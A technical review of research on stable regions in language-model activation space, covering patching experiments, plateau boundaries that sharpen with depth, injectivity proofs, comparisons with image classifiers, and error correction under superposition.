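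Activation patterns follow the opposite rule, since their partition can never become coarser with depth. The ReLU sharpener c shows both rules. Each layer adds two switching points, one on either side of the boundary, so n layers give 2n + 1 activation patterns, or nine after four layers. The network still has only three linear regions (a flat one at 0, a rise and a flat one at 1), and the flat ones widen with every layer. The inputs 0.2 and 0.4 reach 0 and 0.16 after three layers, but both reach exactly 0 after the fourth, and no later layer can separate them. Four layers of g leave the same inputs slightly apart, so a later layer could still move them further apart.

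The proof depends on the fixed context and the single readout position. Later tokens can attend to the last position's intermediate layers, where the two activations were not yet equal. Two activations that give the same next-token prediction could therefore still lead to different text later.

Rounding can also turn an approximate merge into an exact one. Nine layers of g map 0.6 to within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can't represent a number that close to 1, so it rounds this output and the outputs for all larger inputs to 1.

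### Do transformers ever map different inputs to the same activation?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, in exact arithmetic, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last position. A map with this property is called injective. The theorem covers models with analytic components and a limited context length, trained from random initial weights for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

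The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume, where randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing. It isn't zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct weights that separate the prompts, for example by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Gradient descent can distort the space of possible weights, but it can't map a set of positive volume into the zero-volume set where the activations are equal.

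A nonzero distance might still be too small to matter, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶ at any layer they tested. They then took the 10 prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again finding no collisions. The differences were also large enough for their algorithm to recover all the tokens of 100 prompts from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

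In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the activations of any two prompts grew from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Activations also get longer with depth, so this growth does not by itself show that later layers pull prompts apart. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) measured separation in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and found that it stayed roughly stable across layers after rescaling for length. There were no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers, which Von Strauss attributes to the rounding itself.

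These results cover the activations that prompts produce, but patching experiments also insert vectors that no prompt produces, and exact merges do exist among those. In GPT-2, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to all 768 entries does not change what any block computes. The residual stream carries the added number unchanged until the final normalisation removes it, and the original and shifted activations then give identical predictions.

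However, this merge runs along a line, while a stable region has volume. The plateaus in a model like GPT-2 are also only approximately flat, so the merge-only rule doesn't stop later layers from splitting them if those layers amplify the small remaining differences strongly enough.

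## How are stable regions found in a transformer, and how large are they?

Researchers look for stable regions by drawing a line between two real activations and recording how the output changes along it. They can't map the regions directly because activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### Mixing two activations

Janiak and colleagues illustrate the method with two prompts that both begin "The house at the end of the street was". One ends in "very", and its most likely next token is "quiet". The other ends in "in", and its most likely next token is "a". They save the two prompts' activations, A and B, at the last position after the first layer, then rerun the model on the first prompt, replacing A with the mixture A + a(B − A). They measure the distance d(a) between the last-layer activations of the altered and unaltered runs for 50 evenly spaced values of a from 0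 to 1, and plot d(a)/d(1). This ratio is the relative change D_m(t) from the first section, with t = a and m the last layer.

If the output changed at a steady rate, the curve would be a straight line with slope 1. For the two prompts about the house, the curve stays low at first, jumps, and then stays near 1, so A and B lie on different plateaus with a boundary between them. The maximum slope measures how sharp the jump is. If it is 10, the whole change would take a tenth of the path if it all happened at the fastest rate. With 50 points, a slope calculated from neighbouring points can't exceed 49 on a curve that only rises, however abrupt the boundary is.

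The method can miss boundaries because d(a) measures only the distance from the starting output. If the path passes through a third region whose output is as far from A's output as B's is, the curve has one jump even though the path crosses two boundaries.

A mixture of two activations is usually shorter than either of them, which could also affect results near the middle of the path. If A and B have equal length and are at right angles, the midpoint is 29% shorter. Layer normalisation evens out the lengths before each block, but the direction still turns fastest at the midpoint, at about 1.27 times its average rate. This could produce a slight bend in the curve, but not a slope of 5 or 10. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided the problem by rotating A towards B without letting the vector become unusually short, and they still found plateaus.

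### Plateaus surround real activations but not random ones

In an earlier study, Heimersheim and Mendel moved a single activation after the first layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions. They started either from a real activation from a ten-token piece of web text, or from a random vector from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The KL divergence from the original prediction rose immediately around the random vectors, but around the real activations it barely changed until the vector had rotated by about 40°. These plateaus are sizeable, because a 40° rotation moves the tip of a vector by about two-thirds of the vector's length.

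The comparison with random vectors is essential, because a plot of KL divergence always starts flat. The divergence is zero at the starting point and can't be negative, so in a smooth network it first grows with the square of the step. The distance between two activations normally grows in proportion to the step, so it doesn't have this flat start.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used the distance after the last layer for this kind of test because they found that KL divergence tended to obscure the plateaus. They made 1,000 runs from each kind of starting point and counted how many equal-sized steps it took to reach a distance of 20. Runs from real activations typically took more steps than runs from random vectors.

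They also built synthetic activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They replaced the directions in a real activation with others that occur about equally often. The resulting vectors had much weaker plateaus than real activations. When they also matched the angles between the directions, the plateaus were somewhat stronger but still weaker than those of real activations. So plateaus seem to depend on which directions occur together.

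The plateaus in these results surround activations that real text produces. Large areas elsewhere may not be flat, so stable regions may not fill the whole space. Heimersheim and Mendel also warned that their result might show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on vectors unlike its usual activations.

### A doubtful result about directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that a real activation left its plateau sooner when they moved it towards another real activation than when they moved it towards a random vector. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to the directions of its own features.

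Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. A step from an activation x towards a target y follows the direction y − x, so it removes part of x as well as adding part of y, and the removal may have a large effect of its own. They therefore compared these directions with the difference between two other activations, y₁ − y₂, which doesn't involve x. They inserted the altered activations after the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small and averaged the KL divergence over about 2 million tokens.

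Directions computed by subtracting x from the target changed the prediction more, whether the target was real or random. Without the subtraction, real and random directions had almost the same effect. In September 2024, Heimersheim wrote in a note added to the earlier report that he was less confident in the result about directions, and that the new baseline might largely explain it.

The same doubt applies to a similar measurement by Giglemiani and colleagues, whose paths also subtracted the starting activation. Over 1,000 paths towards each kind of target, the steepest point came after an average of 20.6 units of distance when the target was real and 26.2 when it was random.

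This doubt doesn't apply to the plateaus themselves. Heimersheim and Mendel generated random directions in the same way around both kinds of starting point, so the subtraction alone doesn't explain why only the real activations had plateaus. Lee and Heimersheim's curves also start flat, but this is weaker evidence because they plotted KL divergence.

### Training and model size make the curves steeper

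For their main experiment, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from a collection of English books. They tested two OLMo models (1B and 7B parameters) and three Qwen2 models (0.5B, 1.5B and 7B), and always inserted the mixture after the first layer.

In OLMo models with random weights, the curves were close to straight. During training, the median curve developed flat ends and a steep middle, and the median maximum slope rose. This rise levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Among the fully trained models, the larger ones in each family had steeper curves.

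The curves are straight before training, so stacking transformer layers does not by itself produce plateaus. Stable regions also differ from linear regions in that they appear only as a model learns, whereas the ReLU networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained on digits had roughly as many activation regions before training as after.

The effect of size is harder to interpret, because larger models often have more layers. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, so 31 layers act on the mixture after the patched layer in the larger model and only 15 in the smaller. The larger model's steeper curves could come from its greater depth. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B are a better comparison, since both have 28 layers and differ mainly in width.

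### What lies on either side of a boundary?

Janiak and colleagues suspected that a boundary separates prompts with different meanings. They first tested this in Qwen2-0.5B on six hand-picked pairs of prompts, three dissimilar and three similar. The dissimilar pairs, such as the two prompts about the house, gave the flat-jump-flat curve, while the similar pairs gave nearly straight lines. In one similar pair, a woman opens a dusty book and releases a cloud of either "mist" or "dust".

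For the dissimilar pairs, they also measured the score of one prompt's top prediction minus the score of the other's. This difference followed much the same curve as d(a), so the jump in activations coincides with a jump in the model's predictions.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the similar prompts probably share a stable region. A straight line can't establish this on its own, since a model with random weights, which has no stable regions, also produces one. Dividing by d(1) hides how much the output changed in total, so showing that two prompts share a region also requires checking that d(1) is small.

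The labels "similar" and "dissimilar" are also imprecise. One of the dissimilar pairs differs only in whether a woman picks up the phone to call "her" or "him". The two words are close in meaning, but the top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". The boundary here seems to follow the prediction more than the meaning.

In the larger sample, from Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, while pairs with a maximum slope above 10 had different ones. Janiak and colleagues count this as support for a link between stable regions and meaning. But the low-slope pairs include "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little besides their last word.

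The set-up makes this result unsurprising. After one layer, the activation at the last position has had one chance to take in information from earlier tokens, so it probably still reflects mostly the last token. The earlier positions hold the first prompt's activations throughout, so at a = 1 the model processes the second prompt's last activation in the first prompt's context, and the rest of the second prompt has little effect. The experiment shows that different last tokens often lie on different sides of a boundary, but it is much weaker evidence on whether boundaries separate the meanings of whole prompts.

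### More regions or sharper boundaries?

New regions can raise the median slope even if no existing boundary changes. Suppose 40% of pairs cross a boundary and have a slope of 10, while the rest have a slope of 1. The median is then 1. If new regions increase the share of pairs that cross a boundary to 60%, the median becomes 10.

Janiak and colleagues mention that the jumps might also start out at different points along the path and gradually line up. This could make the median curve look steeper, but it would not affect the maximum slope, which they measured separately for each pair. The median curve is also fairly robust to such shifts, because if every curve had the same rising shape and differed only in where it jumped, the median at each point would trace out that shape.

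To look at the regions themselves, they drew two-dimensional slices of the activation space in OLMo-7B. A slice is the plane through three real activations A, B and C, and its points are

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P)

where P is the point on the line through A and B that is closest to C. The numbers α and β run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the slice covers the triangle between the three activations and some of the area around it.

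Each point gets a colour that shows how similar its output is to the outputs for A, B and C. Its red value is 1 − d/d_max, where d is the distance between its output and A's, and d_max is the largest such distance in the slice. The green and blue values are calculated the same way for B and C. A patch of solid colour is therefore a stable region, and a quick change of colour is a boundary.

Before training, the slices show a smooth blend of colours. As training proceeds, patches of solid colour appear and the borders between them become sharper. In some slices, a patch also seems to divide in two, which Janiak and colleagues describe only as a hint of splitting. The slices therefore give some visual support to both sharpening and splitting.

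There are two reasons to be cautious about the hint. First, training changes the first layer as well as the later ones, so A, B and C move, and each slice shows a different plane in a different activation space. Second, the colours combine three functions. Janiak and colleagues compute the red, green and blue parts by inserting X into the first, second and third prompt respectively, so a border in the picture may exist in only one of the three contexts.

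The comparison of model sizes also hints at splitting. In the larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, a larger model may have a boundary between "mist" and "dust" where a smaller one has none. The title of a workshop version of the study, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), mentions only the sharpening, and the abstract describes the experiments as preliminary.

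### How large is a stable region?

In experiments on GPT-2 Small by Giglemiani and colleagues, the average distance between a starting activation and its target was about 40. On paths to another real activation, the steepest point came at 20.6, roughly halfway, which suggests that a typical plateau covers a large part of the distance to another activation.

This doesn't estimate volume, because small differences in width change the volume enormously in 768 dimensions. Halving every width divides the volume by 2^768. A region can also be much narrower in some directions than in others.

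Janiak and colleagues instead compared stable regions with linear ones. In Qwen2, every hidden unit of an MLP block has a gate, a number that controls how much of the unit's signal gets through. The gate's sign roughly corresponds to whether a unit in a ReLU network is on or off. For each pair of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, they recorded the signs of the last layer's gates at the start and end of the path. Typically, hundreds or thousands of gates had different signs at the two ends, while the path seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. They concluded from this count that stable regions are much larger than linear ones.

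A gate whose sign differs at the two ends of the path must have switched at least once along it, so the number of such gates is a lower bound on the number of switching surfaces the path crosses. Janiak and colleagues call this bound weak. It covers the 4,864 gates in the last layer but not those in the other 23 layers, and it misses any gate that switches and then switches back.

It also doesn't show where along the path the gates switch. Each stable region contains many linear regions if the gates switch on the plateaus, but could contain very few if nearly all the gates switch during the jump, in which case most of the linear regions would lie in the narrow boundary. The last layer is a poor place to tell these cases apart because the activation reaching it barely moves while the mixture is on a plateau, so few gates there are likely to switch. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that sign changes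 in every layer of GPT-2 Large became denser at the boundary. A better test would be to count sign changes on the plateaus alone, especially in early layers, where the activation still moves steadily.

Nobody has directly counted stable regions in any of these models. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about size is indirect, and that estimating the number of regions and how it changes with training would strengthen the claim.

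Most of their evidence also concerns activations after the first layer. When they repeated the experiment in Qwen2-1.5B with the mixture inserted after the seventh layer, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle. The later mixture passes through 21 layers instead of 27, so the plateaus could need many layers to form. But A and B are different vectors after the seventh layer, so the two experiments also measure different paths. Separating these effects requires testing many patching and readout layers, as Shinkle and Heimersheim later did in GPT-2 Large.

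It is also unclear how widely the results apply. Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but reported Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, so the exception doesn't cover every Gemma model.

### Are language models continuous instead?

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. It argues that language models learn a continuous form of language even though they train on separate tokens. Marro and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2.

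One set of experiments mixed the input embeddings of two words, such as "apples" and "bananas", and asked Llama 3 questions about the mixture. When asked whether it was red, the model's answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the mixture moved from apples to bananas. When asked whether it was a fruit, the model answered "yes" throughout. When asked for its most common colour, the model answered "green" for mixtures in the middle, which is neither the red of apples nor the yellow of bananas.

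Marro and colleagues also varied the "duration" of tokens by scaling the attention weight each token receives. When a sentence contains four copies of "apple", Llama 3 normally counts four. As they shortened the copies, its answer fell to three, then two, then one. Across 200 counting tasks, the six models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if duration made no difference. These experiments change how strongly the model attends to tokens, rather than moving an activation along a line, so they don't measure stable regions directly.

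The results on mixed words are easier to compare with plateaus because Marro and colleagues also measured how steeply the output changes. A transformer's output always changes continuously along a path between two words, so continuity doesn't rule out plateaus. They took 50 pairs of objects, asked four yes-or-no questions about each pair, and moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. For each path, they divided the steepest slope of the answer's probability by the probability's full range, so a straight line would score 1. The average was 6.2, ranging from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3 Medium. If the transition followed an S-shaped logistic curve, a score of 6.2 would mean that 80% of the change happens within about 18% of the path.

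The final softmax can make a steady change look abrupt, so these slopes are not direct evidence of plateaus in the activations. Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" falls at a constant rate from 10 to −10, and no other token matters. The probability of "yes" then has a maximum slope of 5, about the same as the average for Llama 3. Janiak and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their jumps before the softmax. The interventions also differed in location. Marro and colleagues changed a word in the middle of a question, so attention could carry the mixture to later tokens at every layer, while Janiak and colleagues changed only the last position, after the first layer.

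The two accounts therefore don't conflict over whether the output changes continuously, but they suggest different things about the middle of a path. If there is only one boundary, a mixture should behave like A or like B, except in a narrow zone between them. The green fruit is different, because neither end of the path produces it. On about 21% of the paths that Marro and colleagues tested, the probability of an answer also went at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends. Some of these paths may cross an additional region and others may only have a bump near a boundary, but a median over 1,000 curves would not show either.

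## Does each further layer sharpen the boundaries?

In GPT-2 Large, each further layer sharpens the boundary, at least along the paths that Shinkle and Heimersheim examined in 2025. Theirs is the most direct test because they varied both the patching layer and the readout layer.

### Two prompts that differ in one token

Their prompts come in pairs that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". This removes a complication in the work of Janiak and colleagues, who mixed activations from unrelated prompts. Because the earlier tokens match, inserting the second prompt's activation unchanged reproduces the second prompt's run exactly, so both ends of the path are states the model reaches on real text.

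To get from one activation to the other, Shinkle and Heimersheim rotated the vector step by step while its length changed at a steady rate. At the readout layer, they computed

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where x is the activation in the altered run, and A and B are the activations at the same layer in the two unaltered runs. The distance d is 0 at the first prompt and 1 at the second. On a straight line from A to B, it equals the fraction of the way covered. On a quarter circle it is almost the same (0.26 after a quarter of the arc), so neither the rotation nor the formula produces a plateau by itself.

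Some pairs gave a curve with two plateaus and a jump, while others gave a fairly straight line. Shinkle and Heimersheim show examples of both but focus on the plateaus.

### Three ways to vary the layers

They first kept the patching layer fixed and moved the readout layer, so any difference between two curves comes from the layers between the two readout points. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them, and no single layer created the jump.

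This sweep can't separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of their position, because moving the readout layer up always adds later layers. So they next fixed the readout at the last of the model's 36 layers and moved the patching layer. The earlier they inserted the activation, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the boundary. But moving the patching layer also changes the path, as it did in Janiak and colleagues' comparison of layers 1 and 7.

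In a final sweep, Shinkle and Heimersheim kept the number of layers between patching and readout fixed while moving both to later layers. They repeated this with larger and smaller gaps. Larger gaps gave sharper boundaries. For a given gap, earlier layers sharpened boundaries more than later ones, but plateaus still appeared when patching happened late in the model. They conclude that all the layers have a similar effect, which varies in strength.

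If the layers were identical, as in the two-attractor map, the curve for a given starting path would depend only on how many layers acted on it. GPT-2 Large comes fairly close to this. Its later layers may have a weaker effect because a block output of a given size changes a late activation by a smaller proportion, since activations get longer with depth. Alternatively, the later paths may differ, since a mixture of two heavily processed activations might be less like what the model normally handles. The fixed-gap sweep moves the path and the layers together, so it can't separate these explanations.

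### The MLP blocks produce the plateaus

Either kind of block could in principle be responsible. Attention is plausible because its softmax, like the one at the end of the model, can make a steady change look abrupt. For example, if the difference between a head's scores for two earlier tokens rises steadily from −8 to 8 along the path, 80% of the change in its weights happens within 27% of the path, so the head's output has two plateaus with a boundary between them.

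To find out which blocks matter, Shinkle and Heimersheim averaged each attention block's output over all the steps of the path, then reran the path with each block's output fixed at its average. The curves hardly changed. When they fixed the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared. Variation in the MLP outputs is therefore necessary for plateaus in these examples, and largely sufficient.

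With the MLPs frozen, the curve should be close to straight unless attention bends it. The residual stream carries the original mixture forward unchanged, and the frozen MLPs only add constant vectors, which don't bend the path. The test therefore shows that attention didn't bend it either. The choice of prompts may also limit attention's role, because the whole difference between two prompts enters at the last position. A difference in an earlier word could reach that position only through attention.

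Layer normalisation is another nonlinear operation that could contribute. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the basic experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced layer normalisation with a linear operation and fine-tuned the model. The curves were almost identical, but the boundaries were slightly less sharp, perhaps because fine-tuning had not fully repaired the damage from the replacement.

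This doesn't rule out layer normalisation as a contributor to the sharpening in ordinary models. The modified model was first trained with it, and the remaining parts may have taken over its role during fine-tuning. In the original model, the activation becomes shorter near the boundary. A step of fixed size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one, so layer normalisation amplifies changes there too.

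### How a modest peak in each layer makes a steep boundary

The next step was to measure how sensitive each MLP block is along the path. With layer normalisation left out, the Jacobian of an MLP block is

J = W_out diag(g′(z)) W_in, with z = W_in h′

where diag(g′(z)) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each hidden unit's nonlinear function at its current input. Only this middle matrix changes along the path. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured the size of J by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It peaked at the boundary, in the same part of the path where the activations moved furthest from one step to the next.

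With attention held constant, a layer turns a small difference v between two activations into v + Jv, and the growth factors multiply across layers, as the slopes did in the two-attractor map. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of a path crosses a boundary. Each layer stretches differences there by a factor of 1.2 and leaves all other differences unchanged. If all the steps point in the same direction, the boundary's share of the total change grows as follows:

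| Layers | Stretch at the boundary | Share of the total change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 41% |
| 20 | 38 | 81% |
| 35 | 591 | 98% |

After 35 layers, the curve has two nearly flat plateaus, although no layer was especially steep. Shinkle and Heimersheim illustrate this process with a series of layers that all have the same smooth, shallow peak, and the resulting curves look much like the real model's.

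In this example, no layer pulls activations together on the plateaus. The plateaus are flat only relative to the growing distance between A and B. A flat stretch in d therefore doesn't show that small differences shrink as they pass through the model. They may just grow more slowly than differences at the boundary.

The peaks in the Jacobian also became narrower in deeper layers, but Shinkle and Heimersheim warn that this would happen even if deeper MLP blocks did not have sharper boundaries of their own. The steps along the path start out evenly spaced, and the layers then move them towards the two ends. By a late layer, few steps are still near the boundary, so only those few show high sensitivity.

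In the two-attractor map, for example, each layer is most sensitive to values between 0.1 and 0.9. Of the original inputs, 80% are in this range when they reach the first layer, but only 20% are when they reach the fifth. The sensitive zone therefore appears four times narrower at the fifth layer, even though the two layers are identical.

The position of the peaks is more informative than their width. The early layers already had a broad peak in the same part of the path where the later layers had a narrow one. A boundary that grows steadily across layers should produce this pattern, so the evidence on this path favours sharpening over splitting.

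The Frobenius norm is still a crude measure for this purpose. It combines the response to changes in all 1,280 dimensions of GPT-2 Large's activations, while the path moves in only one direction at a time. A large Jacobian can even shrink a difference v between two activations. If Jv is −0.9v, only a tenth of v remains after the layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest measuring the response in the direction of the path instead, which would show whether each layer stretches or shrinks steps along it.

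### Many small switches can form one steep boundary

The hidden units of the MLP blocks provide the most direct link between linear regions and stable regions. At each step along the path, Shinkle and Heimersheim counted how many units had switched on or off since the previous step, then divided by the distance the block's input had moved. This switching rate showed a moderate jump at the plateau boundary, which was fairly consistent across layers. The jump didn't occur elsewhere on the path or for the pair without plateaus.

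An example shows why switches should collect there. Suppose a function is built from ReLU units, and its slope changes by at most 0.5 whenever a unit switches. To go from flat to a slope of 10 and back to flat, it needs at least 20 switches to raise the slope and another 20 to lower it. If the rise is narrow, these switches lie close together. There are then at least 40 boundaries between linear regions but only one between stable regions.

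The changes in slope at the switches also have to add up. If 40 units alternately raised and lowered the slope by 0.5, it would never exceed 0.5, and the function would have just as many linear regions but no steep boundary. A high density of switches therefore may indicate a steep boundary, but one has to check the slope as well. In GPT-2 Large, the density of switches and the slope rise in the same place.

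The division by distance matters because sharpening alone can crowd switching points together. Suppose the fifth layer in a stack of two-attractor maps has nine switching points, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9 in its own input. All nine lie between 0.40 and 0.60 when traced back to the original input, because the first four layers have stretched that interval across most of the range. Switches counted per step of the original path would peak at the boundary, even though they are evenly spaced in the layer's own input. Shinkle and Heimersheim's division removes this effect, so the jump they found means that the units switch more densely at the boundary.

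A GELU has no sharp switching point, so the count is only approximate. They propose repeating the count in the OPT family of language models, whose MLP blocks use ReLUs instead.

### Image classifiers show a similar pattern

Research on image classifiers provides an independent comparison in which the boundaries between classes are known. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a network enlarges small volumes of its input space in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*. The magnification is √det(JᵀJ), where J is the Jacobian of the map from the input to a hidden layer. For a two-dimensional input, it is the factor by which a small patch grows in area. It isn't interchangeable with the Frobenius norm of J, because a map that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other tenfold leaves areas unchanged but has a Frobenius norm of about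 10.

In very wide networks with random weights, the magnification depends only on an input's distance from the origin, not on the task. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of eight units each to separate points on either side of a wavy line. After training, areas near the line were enlarged at all three layers, and the contrast between the most and least enlarged areas increased with depth. They observe that most of the learning happened in the first layer, while the later layers marked the boundary more clearly.

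They found the same trend in ResNet-34, an image classifier with residual connections, which they trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. They mixed the pixels of a car and a dog in varying proportions and measured the magnification after each of the network's four groups of layers. After every group, the magnification was largest near the boundary between classes. The contrast between the boundary and the test images themselves was smallest after the first group and largest after the last. As in the first sweep in GPT-2 Large, the path stays the same and only the readout point moves.

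Other slices through the same input space suggest that the magnification depends on which classes the network distinguishes. It was greatest where several class boundaries met. It also rose at boundaries where the network's classification was wrong, but not between three correctly classified images of one class. The pattern appeared in a network trained without labels by a method called Barlow Twins, but not clearly in one trained by another such method, SimCLR.

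These results come from two-dimensional toy problems or thin slices through the space of images, and most points on a line between two photographs don't look like photographs. A later version of the same study, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2026), still reports magnification along decision boundaries as its main result.

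In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked the switching surfaces during training. They surrounded each data point with a small set of nearby points and counted, in each layer, the hidden units that were on for some of these points and off for others. This count, which they call local complexity, usually fell at the start of training and then rose. It fell again long after the network had fitted its training data.

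To find where the switching surfaces went, Humayun and colleagues calculated the exact linear regions in a plane through three training images. The network was a four-layer ReLU classifier trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. Late in training, large linear regions surrounded the images, and a dense band of small ones had formed along the decision boundary. They call this "region migration". The network's slope was also highest in that band, and they argue that the crowding allows the output to switch sharply from one class to another. During the same period, the network became more resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors.

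Part of this crowding may come from the stretching effect described above, because the maps show the switching surfaces of all the layers traced back to the input space. The maps also compare different moments in training, so they don't show what each layer adds in a finished network. But they show that a network can add linear regions near a boundary without adding another decision region.

Humayun and colleagues also saw local complexity fall late in training in a 12-layer GPT model that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. A transformer trained on modular addition, with GELU units in its MLP blocks, behaved similarly. But migration doesn't always appear. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the other examples in a training batch, local complexity kept rising. Humayun and colleagues don't have a theoretical explanation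 for why migration happens so late.

### How far does the result reach?

The case for layer-by-layer sharpening in language models depends heavily on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and on a forum post rather than a peer-reviewed paper. Shinkle and Heimersheim have published their code, so others can check the experiments. But they chose most of their examples for having plateaus, so those examples can't show how common sharpening is. The straight curves for other pairs show that additional layers don't sharpen every path.

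Like the measure that Janiak and colleagues used, their distance can obscure a third region. If that region's output lies 10 units from A and 1 unit from B, the curve is flat at 0.91 there, which is easy to mistake for part of the plateau at 1. Two regions that are each equally far from A and B would both give 0.5, so the curve might not show a boundary between them. The distances between successive steps avoid this problem because they aren't measured relative to the endpoints. In the plateau example, these distances peaked at the same place as the jump, which makes an overlooked boundary on that path less likely.

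The choice of pairs limits the result more seriously. The prompts in each pair end in different tokens, so their activations already differ when they enter the first layer. A later layer is more likely to split a region of similar activations, such as those for the same word in two different contexts, but the experiment included no pairs of this kind. It could therefore easily detect sharpening but had little chance of detecting splits.

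Newer models do have plateaus and boundaries. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim altered activations after layer 2 in their six models and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. They avoided the last layer, which Shinkle and Heimersheim used for their patching sweep, because it behaves atypically. They chose the wide gap because of the GPT-2 result, so they treated the effect of the gap as established and didn't test it separately.

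*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers sampled activations at random from web text and other documents, so they didn't choose pairs for their plateaus. For each pair, they drew a circle around the origin through both activations, rescaling them where necessary, and ran all its points through a short block of layers (only layers 16 to 19 in Llama 3.1 8B). They then measured the speed of the output, which is how far it moved for each small turn around the circle.

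The speed was low near each activation and higher between them, in a stretch that Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier. Synthetic activations with similar statistics generally shared one low-speed zone, without a barrier. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with 128 new pairs of real activations, a randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a synthetic pair between 93.8% and 99.6% of the time. Finlayson and colleagues also saw signs that the MLP blocks were the main source of the effect.

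This extends the GPT-2 findings to larger and newer models and shows that a few middle layers are enough to produce a measurable boundary. It doesn't show how the boundary changes with each added layer, which would require measuring the same circle at a series of readout layers. The evidence that sharpness increases with the number of layers still comes mainly from GPT-2 Large.

Finlayson and colleagues also mapped three activations at once, which reduces the problem of the hidden third region. They sent the surface of a sphere through layers 16 to 21 of OLMo 3 7B and recorded how much each small patch expanded. Because this measure is local, it can reveal a boundary anywhere on the surface, at any distance from the endpoints. The maps for six random sets of three activations show low-expansion areas packed together on one side of the sphere, with higher-expansion zones between them. Finlayson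 and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts.

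## Is the sharpening a form of error correction?

Sharpening would help a network that has to stop small errors from building up. If each layer moves slightly wrong activations towards the nearest correct state, it flattens the area around that state and steepens the boundary with the neighbouring state. Language models may need such correction because they seem to store more features than their activations have dimensions.

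### Why crowded features interfere

Researchers call this kind of storage superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write an activation as

a = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + f_mφ_m

where f_k is 1 if feature k is present and 0 if it is absent, φ_k is the direction for that feature, and m is larger than the number of dimensions d. Only a few features are present at once. A later layer can estimate f_k by taking the dot product of the activation with a read-off vector for that feature. But at most d directions can be at right angles to each other, so some of the m directions overlap, and the reading for one feature picks up part of the others. This is interference.

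For example, a 16-dimensional space can represent 32 features, each with its own direction of length 1. The first 16 directions lie along the coordinate axes. The other 16 have entries of 1/4 or −1/4, with signs chosen so that these directions are perpendicular to each other. We read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other axis features read 0, but all 16 features in the second set read 0.25 or −0.25, although none of them is present. These false readings can reach 0.5 with two axis features present, and 1 with four. So this scheme works only if few features are present at a time.

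Computing with such features adds further errors. Hänni and colleagues show how one layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer hidden units than pairs. Each unit adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only if at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the units whose subsets contain both features 1 and 2 gives an estimate of their AND. Suppose there are ten such units, feature 1 is present but feature 2 is not, and one of the ten subsets contains another feature that is present. That unit outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the average is 0.1 when it should be 0.

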